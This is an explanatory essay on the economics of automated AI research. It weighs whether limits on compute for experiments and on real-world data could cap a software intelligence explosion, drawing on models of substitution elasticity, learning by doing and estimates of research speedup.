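At an elasticity of one half, research input cannot exceed twice the output-scaled input. It nearly reaches that limit in the first five years and afterward grows only as fast as output. If λ is 0.7, progress is then about 1.8 times as fast as with the original research input, compared with about 7 times at an elasticity of 1.

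An elasticity of 0.9 also makes the inputs gross complements, but research input can then rise to as much as 512 times the output-scaled input. An economy would still reach that limit in the very long run, but the limit would have little effect over a decade or two. Trammell and Korinek's argument is therefore strong for the near future only if the elasticity is well below 1.

The limit also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of one half, the limit is twice the output-scaled input if information has a weight of 50%, and ten times that input if the weight is 10%. The right weights probably differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) models fields ranging from software design to cancer treatment, and finds that how much AI speeds up research depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong such bottlenecks are.

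Trammell and Korinek's evidence for complementarity comes from AI scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's errors to the computing power and data used to train it. With a fixed amount of data, adding computing power reduces errors only down to a certain level, which implies that computing power and data are gross complements. But these formulas describe a fixed training method, and one purpose of research is to find better methods. They also don't directly cover research on engines or drugs.

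### What each input grows with

Few research inputs fit neatly into either group.

| Input to research | What it mainly grows with | How it could grow faster than output |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | Effective computation | More efficient software and chips |
| Experiment compute | Physical computing power, and software efficiency if small trials are informative | Better chips, or a larger share of spending |
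| Laboratory equipment | Output | Cheaper or more capable instruments |
| Data from use | Number of users and how much they use the product | Rapid adoption, until most people have it |
| Production experience | Total amount produced so far | New products, which start from a low total |
| Trial patients | Number of people with the condition | Recruiting a larger share of them |

Experiment compute is the hardest input to classify. More efficient software lets researchers run more trials on the same chips if they can learn what they need from small models. But if they have to test each idea at the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing, better software may not increase the number of trials.

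Data from use and production experience can grow much faster than the economy while a product is new, but their growth slows as it matures. A product that goes from 1 million users to 100 million in five years generates about 100 times as much data, even if economic output rises by only 16% in that time. A manufacturer that built its first 100 aircraft last year can double its experience by building another 100 this year, while one that has already built 1,000 would add only 10%.

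Patients for clinical trials may be scarcer than any input that grows with the economy. A country that becomes twice as rich can afford twice as many trials, but the number of people with a given cancer doesn't double.

### Older models in which research runs on equipment

Growth theorists considered a version of this question before automated research seemed likely. *International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change* (Rivera-Batiz and Romer, 1991) divided the economy into research and manufacturing.

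In the simplest models of this kind, research uses only knowledge and skilled people, so research input is proportional to the number of researchers. Rivera-Batiz and Romer acknowledged that this was too simple, since real laboratories use a "vast number of specialized inputs". In a companion paper, they let research use specialised equipment as manufacturing does, which economists call the "lab equipment" approach. In its usual form, society turns part of its output into new designs much as it turns part into machines, and research input is proportional to output.

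The effect of automating research depends on which model is right. If research uses people, automation switches it from an input that grows with the population to one that grows with output. Automation makes no difference if research already uses output. Trammell drew this conclusion in an interview with Epoch AI, but called it too extreme and thought the model based on researchers was closer to the truth. Laboratories employ many people, and people still choose which experiments to run.

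Automation turns a model in which research depends on people into a lab-equipment model, in which research inputs are bought with the economy's output. Those inputs can grow faster than output only if research runs mainly on something that becomes much cheaper as technology advances, as computation has.

### How much AI can learn inside a data centre

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes a particularly strong view of what AI needs from the outside world. It argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious interaction with the real world.

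This view goes too far for subjects in which a computer can both set a problem and check the answer. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, needed no new information from the economy. The view is more convincing for problems that nobody knows how to simulate. A simulator could test 10,000 factory layouts overnight, but the tests wouldn't reveal that a part warps in humid weather if the simulator's builders didn't know it. Somebody has to run a real factory, or at least test the part in humid air.

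Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues in detail that research on AI software needs little new information of this kind. Laboratories can use the same data in every experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more data. The research could also produce a learning method that needs far less data to master each new job.

AI models trained on one kind of task often do badly on others, but Forethought argues that the methods of learning that produce them transfer much better. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both. Engineers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control too.

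Forethought expects shortages of data to slow progress in AI software. Today's models learned about AI research from millions of explanations and programs written by people, and nothing comparable will exist for techniques that AI invents. Also, once training data is as good as the best human experts can make it, AI will have to use scarce computing power to produce something better. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an explosion in AI software take more than twice as long, and argues that progress would still accelerate because the slowdown is about the same at every stage.

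Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the assumption that a lack of data slows every improvement by the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If a lack of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. If the delay compounds, so that the first time is multiplied by 1.5, the second by 1.5 twice and the third by 1.5 three times, all three take about 18 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportional delay, but nobody has observed AI research at that stage.

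### Getting more information from the same economy

An input that grows with output can contribute more to research if researchers learn more from each observation. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding that the amount of data needed to train AI to a given ability has roughly halved each year. If research in general became more data-efficient at that rate, each observation would yield 32 times as much useful information after five years. With output also up 16%, total useful information would rise 37-fold. In the example above, with an elasticity of one half, research input would then rise 64-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

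Forethought reported this trend in its 2025 review, but its 2026 article describes the improvement for language models as unclear. AI does have plenty of room to improve, because people learn many skills from far less data. Trammell and Korinek conclude that AI could close a 10,000-fold gap within one to two decades, since halving the data it needs every year would close the gap in about 13 years.

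Some questions require a minimum number of observations, however clever the researcher is. Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 52%. If the only evidence is whether each patient recovers, a standard trial needs about 20,000 patients to detect the difference reliably. A better researcher might find something more informative to measure, but the recovery data contain the same limited information no matter who analyzes them.

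Researchers can also collect more of the information that the economy already produces. Most of what people learn at work goes unrecorded. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job. The main obstacle may be that companies refuse to share what they know, since it could help their competitors. Forethought expects many companies to accept deals in which AI trained on their data works only for them, although AI would then learn more slowly than if companies pooled their data.

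A single AI company can also grow much faster than the economy. If its revenue doubles each year, so can its spending on chips and data, with little visible effect on GDP. The company can't keep growing this fast once it accounts for a large part of the economy.

These gains from using a larger share of the economy can be large, but they are all temporary because the share can't keep rising. If research drew on ten times as much of the economy's activity, the effect would be the same as that of the tenfold rise in research spending described earlier, which eventually triples technology even at a return ratio of one third. Relying on an input that grows with output can therefore rule out a permanent acceleration while still allowing growth to speed up dramatically for a couple of decades.

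The limit might also disappear if the information helped machines take over production. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work generates data, data makes machines better at the same and related tasks, and firms use machines wherever they are cheaper than people. With a fixed amount of capital, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. But if firms can keep investing in more machines, growth becomes explosive, even when each additional piece of data is worth much less than the one before.

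The information in this model scales with output, but it doesn't prevent an explosion because output stops depending on human labour. Farboodi and colleagues therefore describe the exception Trammell and Korinek allow, in which AI goes on to automate production. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Until that happens, computation could limit progress in one field while information limits it in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Improving an algorithm is often a well-defined task with a quick test, so progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate through computation alone. The broad abilities could lag far behind if they depend on data that only the wider economy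 produces. GDP might then grow little faster, even during an explosion in AI software.

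## Whether AI research is limited by computing power for experiments

Better AI researchers can rewrite a training program in an afternoon, but chip factories and data centres take years to build, so any explosive progress in AI software would have to happen largely on existing chips.

Apart from its need for computing power, AI research looks like the easiest kind of research to automate. It needs no wet laboratory, patients or prototypes, and an AI researcher can have an idea, write the code and start the test without anyone moving an object. But researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to train a model to find out. That takes experiment compute, the computing power used for trial training runs and tests. Unlike most inputs that grow with the economy, chips do more work as software improves. Disagreement about whether compute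 limits AI research is largely about how far that helps.

Sceptics accept that abundant AI researchers would plan experiments better and waste fewer of them, but they expect those gains to run out. Once experiments can't be designed any better, they argue, progress on a fixed number of chips will slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find and each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

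### Unlimited researchers on a fixed number of chips

Let R be research labour, whether people or machines supply it, and let X be experiment compute, with both measured relative to today's amounts. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines them with the standard formula for two inputs. With equal weights, research input is

N = (½R^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

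Forethought treats N as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If ρ is negative, labour and experiments are gross complements, and R^ρ shrinks towards zero as R grows. With X fixed at 1, the formula then approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2, this limit is 2^5, so even infinitely many researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
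|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8 if experiments have a weight of two thirds, and rises to 243 if they have a weight of one third.

Epoch AI's argument for a low ceiling, which Forethought quotes, relies on Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

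Each ceiling applies to the pace of progress at today's level of technology, and it falls as ideas get harder to find. Suppose the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, β is one half and software efficiency now triples every year. With unlimited labour from the start, efficiency would improve about 1,000-fold in less than two years, but by then it would be improving no faster than it is today. A compute bottleneck can therefore end an explosion but still allow a great deal of progress first.

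Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth would require if the supply of chips were fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the return ratio has to exceed 1, as in the simplest loop. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the ratio has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour, which is 2 when the weights are equal. The estimate of 1.89 for language models that Tadepalli cites would meet the first condition but fall just short of 2. If the elasticity is below 1, no return ratio is high enough. Growth could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that progress got easier as technology advanced, but then a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

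### Evidence from four AI companies

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the wage relative to the price of computing.

Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that if the price of computing halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much computing per employee. Labour and computing power would then be gross substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

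The second estimate counts how many experiments the size of the largest models a company can run, instead of its raw computing power. Suppose a company has 30 units of computing power for research and its largest training run takes 10. It can run three full-size experiments, and if both figures grow tenfold, it can still run only three. More efficient software doesn't change this, because it improves the experiments and the largest model in the same proportion. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and frontier-size experiments can't substitute for each other at all.

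The result reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When the input is frontier-size experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they have no good replacement for it.

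Random error is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, are large and allow for guesswork in the data, but the roughly 95% range around the first estimate is still entirely above 1, and the range around the second is entirely below 1.

A more serious weakness in the data is that none of the companies regularly publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would do little harm, because the method uses changes within each company. But the number of frontier-size experiments is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so the second estimate assumes that this number never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. On the other hand, taking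 account of model size changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Forethought argues that the number of experiments limits AI research, and that this number rises as software becomes more efficient. An explosion in AI software would then increase both inputs to research, which would raise the ceilings in the table. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those.

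Forethought answers this reply by arguing that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. The largest training runs have grown much faster in that time than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can now run fewer such experiments than before. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against perfect complementarity, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form. The leading companies have also gained a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run may have fallen less than the world total suggests.

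Some improvements are hard to find with small models. A model must already be fairly capable to learn to use tools or reason through a long problem, so a very small one might show no benefit from a method that works well at a larger size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a statistical estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that would be an improvement of about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for large ones. A laboratory that tested its ideas only on small models could have missed much of the additional improvement at large scale.

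That pattern may arise partly because developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work for models they could train on those chips.

A company could also train its next model with a tenth of the computing power, which would let it run ten times as many experiments close to the model's final size. At recent rates of improvement, better algorithms would make up for the tenfold cut in about two years. If the extra experiments made algorithms improve several times faster, this would take much less time.

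### Better use of each experiment

Abundant researchers could also get more out of the same chips. Forethought suggests several ways, such as making every part of the code more efficient, designing more informative experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Suppose better code halves the computing power an experiment needs, early stopping halves it again, and better selection doubles the share of experiments that teach researchers something. The same chips could then run eight times as many informative experiments. A washing machine factory has far less room for such gains, which is one reason to expect the manufacturing figures to overstate how much computing power limits AI research. But sceptics point out that a company can make most of these gains only once.

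Economists' estimates also cover only hiring more workers, not making workers better. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The sample is tiny, but if that guess is even roughly right, better judgement can make up for many experiments that researchers lack the computing power to run.

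The limit may also weaken over time. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, and Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That might be true of schedules and software, but new research methods need testing, and those tests would need the same limited supply of chips.

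Finally, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited skilled labour, Forethought considers a ceiling below a 10-fold speedup implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful. It therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This is an informed judgement, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

Overall, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. This is a demanding threshold for an explosion. With a ceiling of 32 and the other figures in the earlier example, reaching it would take about 18 years even with unlimited labour. Forethought's scenario therefore requires a ρ much closer to zero, a slower increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, or software that keeps reducing the computing power experiments need.

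### Slow corporations

One thought experiment is meant to estimate the speedup without relying on a particular formula. It compares three imaginary companies that have different amounts of labour but the same total computing power, 10 million Nvidia H100 chip-years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
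| Quality of staff | Median for a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Among the world's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. In one calendar year they do 50 years' worth of thinking, so the chips seem 50 times slower to them.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, despite its huge supply of chips. The thought experiment suggests that it would get at most as far as NormalCorp does in a tenth of a year. NormalCorp has 50 times as much working time as SlowCorp and five times as many people, and AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is even larger. If NormalCorp progresses at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the best guess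 is about 20 times.

The main objection is that the two steps need not be symmetrical. Today's research methods have developed around today's mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would fail partly because nobody has learned to work with so many chips and so little time, and a company that had always faced those conditions would do much better. In the formula above, with a ρ of −0.5, cutting labour 50-fold makes progress 16 times slower, while increasing it 50-fold makes progress only 3 times faster. With a ρ of 0, both changes alter the speed of progress by a factor of about 7. Anyone who assumes symmetry is therefore already assuming a weak bottleneck.

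Defenders reply that there is nothing special about the present mix of researchers and computing power. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers kept finding good uses for it. But they had more than a decade to adapt, and the number of frontier-size experiments, which may be the input that matters, has grown far less than total computing power.

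### What AI researchers think the constraints are

AI researchers often mention computing power as a limit, but they disagree about how serious it is. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Possible constraints on automating AI research came up in 16 interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 and data in 5. Some interviewees saw computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

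Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. If they are right, a lack of judgement may limit automated researchers before computing power does.

These numbers don't reliably measure how common each view is among researchers. Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly through personal recommendations. They also asked open questions, so a researcher who didn't mention computing power may still consider it a constraint.

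### How companies divide their computing power

Companies' budgets show how heavily AI research depends on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
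|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often between short trials than during a long training run. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing as training, unless the news report behind that assumption defined training much more broadly.

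Serving customers also takes a large share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years before, which is growth of about fourfold a year. At that rate, the number of chips can be treated as fixed only for months at a time. With unlimited labour, four times as many chips would raise the pace of progress fourfold. But the computing power used in training runs has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the number of frontier-size experiments might not rise.

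Companies have only recently begun to run AI researchers on a large scale, which takes chips away from experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public figures on how much any laboratory spends on running AI researchers.

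Such figures would be useful evidence about the elasticity. If AI labour and experiments are gross complements, then as AI researchers become cheaper to run, companies should eventually use a smaller share of their computing power on them and a larger share on experiments. If they are gross substitutes, the share used on AI researchers should keep rising. OpenAI's increase doesn't show which is true, because its models were also becoming able to do new kinds of work.

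Using more AI doesn't necessarily speed up research proportionally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. But it appears to be rising.

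### What randomised computing budgets would settle

Existing data can't isolate the effect of computing power on AI research, because companies give more chips to projects they consider promising, and those projects would probably do better anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Any consistent difference in the teams' progress would then come from the resources.

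The amounts would have to vary a lot. With experiment compute held constant, the formula predicts these speedups from adding labour.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Doubling a team would reveal almost nothing about the ceiling, since the result would be nearly the same with a ceiling of 32 as with none. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both would be cheaper, but it has the same problem, because few managers could tell a 40% improvement from a 37% one.

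Testing the effect of a hundredfold increase in researchers would be extremely expensive with humans, but a laboratory could use AI agents instead. It would have to keep the total number of chips for experiments constant as it added agents. In AIRA2 and the robot trials, each new agent came with its own equipment, so those results can't show what happens when labour alone grows.

A laboratory could also test whether research needs experiments on frontier-size models. It would randomly assign teams to experiment on models of different sizes, then test their best ideas in a much larger training run. If ideas from small models worked as well as ideas from large ones, there would be a much stronger case that computing power is only a weak bottleneck. Only a few companies have enough chips for the larger training run.

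The length of the experiment also matters, because a team that receives a hundred times as many agents for two weeks will probably use them much as it used the first few. Letting some teams keep their new budgets for a year would show whether they find ways of working that need fewer experiments, as Jones's explanation of the long-run estimates predicts.

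## Learning from production, use and physical trials

Automated researchers could run short of information from the real economy even if they had enough computing power for experiments. How much that would hold them back depends on how much past progress came from experience and how much of that experience a good enough researcher could do without.

### How costs fall with experience

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a factory's cost of making a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number it has made doubles. In symbols, Wright's law is

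cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a common finding for aircraft. Suppose the first aircraft of a new model takes 100,000 hours of labour.

| Aircraft | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 100th | 22,700 |
| 1,000th | 10,800 |

The savings come quickly at first. If the factory makes 100 aircraft a year, labour per aircraft falls by more than three quarters in the first year. Halving it again requires 8.6 times as much experience, which takes another 7.6 years, and the next halving takes 65 years. Costs keep falling at a steady rate only if output keeps growing. When output grows by 3% a year, costs eventually fall by about 1% a year.

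Kenneth Arrow brought this idea into growth theory in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). One of his examples was a Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where output per hour worked rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with almost no new investment. In Arrow's model, technology improves without anyone doing research, as a by-product of investment, because the people who make and use each new machine have new problems to solve.

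Learning of this kind has the same weakness as automated research with a low return ratio. If all technology improved with experience, b were one third and production still needed people, technology would grow in the long run at half the rate of the population. The model of automated research gives the same result when the return ratio is one third.

### Whether experience causes the savings

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that experience lowers costs. When a product gets cheaper for some other reason, customers buy more of it, so total production rises too. Progress elsewhere, such as better steel or cheaper electronics, can lower costs without any learning at the factory.

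Ordinary data can seldom separate these explanations, because output often grows at a steady rate. Suppose it grows by 30% a year while costs fall by 8% a year. This fits a 20% saving per doubling of experience and an 8% annual saving from outside progress equally well. If a government suddenly doubled the total number of units ever made, costs would fall by a further 20% under the first explanation but no further under the second.

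US military production in the Second World War is a better test. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and their orders rose sharply before levelling off and falling. Experience and time were therefore less closely correlated than usual. Ford, for example, began making an armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production drastically by the following spring. Labour per car fell throughout, so the savings didn't depend on a high rate of production.

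*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses three sets of wartime records to estimate how much of the fall in costs came with experience and how much with the passage of time.

| Records | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of total savings that came with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
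| Prices in military contracts | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally overall, though products varied a great deal. This is good evidence that higher production lowers costs, but weaker evidence that workers and managers learn by doing, because "experience" here includes anything that increased along with total production. For example, a 1965 study of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, credited the yards' falling labour needs to learning. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the improvement came from additional capital. Lafond and colleagues also had no figures for research on each product, which may have made the effects of experience and time look larger than they were.

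The wartime results can't show whether a lack of experience would hold back automated research. The equation behind them assumes that outside progress cuts costs by the same percentage whether a factory has made ten aircraft or ten thousand. It therefore rules out the possibility, which worries Trammell and Korinek, that research achieves little without information from production.

Lafond and colleagues also review two other studies that are more relevant to that worry, and both weaken it somewhat. A study of the chemical industry found that costs followed experience most closely for products whose manufacture the company had specifically researched. Large production runs may have made that research worth paying for, since a saving of $1 a unit is worth more on a million units than on a thousand. If so, cheap automated researchers could make many of the same improvements without waiting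 for production to grow. The other study found that new technologies often improve a great deal before anyone sells them.

### What AI learns from its users

The AI industry's closest equivalent to production experience is data from use, such as the corrections people make to a model's answers or the code they decide to keep. Trammell and Korinek think AI may need workplace records. These would add knowledge that nobody has written down. For instance, an experienced insurance investigator may recognise a suspicious claim from details that no manual mentions.

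What companies pay for such records is one indication of how much AI depends on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the standard result that if a cost-minimising firm spends 10% of its budget on an input, 1% more of that input raises its output by about 0.1%. The share of spending that goes to expert-written examples and training environments (simulated settings in which AI practises tasks and receives a score) would therefore indicate how much additional data would raise an AI company's output. But almost no public estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data. The paper suggests building partial estimates from information about suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, though these would leave out the data that companies get free from their users.

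A dispute between mathematicians and OpenAI shows how little outsiders know about that free data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent almost a year working on equations of fluid motion, and put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about closely related equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that anyone looked up the pair's data to solve it, and points out that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, complains that AI companies don't explain what they do when they use customers' data to improve their models.

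AI needs fewer human records where a computer can check the answers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude took about eleven days to produce a complete Lean proof of that theorem. The theorem is that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and that the same holds for all higher powers. A developer can use such checks to produce training data. If one attempt in 1,000 at a set of hard problems succeeds, a million attempts yield 1,000 correct solutions and require only computation.

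Artificial data is much less useful without a reliable check, because a model that learns from its own answers may also learn its own mistakes. A program can verify a proof or time code, but it can't determine whether a new hospital schedule will exhaust the nurses. More data-efficient algorithms would also ease the data shortage in areas like this, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research arguing that most algorithmic progress in AI has been in data efficiency.

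### How far AI can speed up a field

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) provides a framework for comparing fields that need very different amounts of outside information. It uses AI's share of research tasks, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks to estimate a speedup.

The strength of these bottlenecks is analogous to the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Jones's main example uses an elasticity of one half, which makes tasks strong complements. The example also assumes that two thirds of a laboratory's budget goes to people and one third to machines and everything else, a split based on US and international statistics.

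If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, while people still did all their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks would no longer limit it, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory could spend its whole budget on people.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over human tasks. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people still do, and let q be how many times as productive the machines become. If machines start with half of all the tasks, Jones's formula becomes

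speedup = 1 / (⅔h + ⅓(2 − h)/√q)²

The table gives the initial speedup for the same research budget.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

AI that takes over 90% of human tasks and makes machines ten times as productive speeds up research more than infinitely productive AI that takes over only half. For a tenfold overall speedup, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

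These figures may still be too high for laboratory sciences. The third of the budget not spent on people also pays for buildings, chemicals, microscopes and other things that AI can't replace. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour tasks, the 2.25 in the top row would fall to 1.44.

The elasticity is the least certain part of the calculation. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about one half. But it compared teams of different people, and machines might combine with people differently. Jones also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much.

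The framework measures progress for a given amount of money and leaves out waiting time. If a trial has to follow patients for a year, a bigger budget can't shorten that. For research that depends on such trials, the table could be too optimistic even if its estimates of tasks and productivity are right.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but drug development much less. In line with this prediction, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months in 2026, either alone or with people.

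OpenAI used about 10,000 agents that could message each other to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. They proved that the equations can break down, with a fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The proof took 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. If all the agents ran throughout the first 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in less than four days.

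The agents generated about 130 billion tokens. Willison calculates that these would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's best model at the time. The true cost of the unreleased model may differ, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also put it in the millions.

Some of the work was sequential. About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler version of the problem that leaves out friction. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents to that problem and passed useful findings between groups. The groups varied in size, but OpenAI's account gives no results by group size, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as 10,000.

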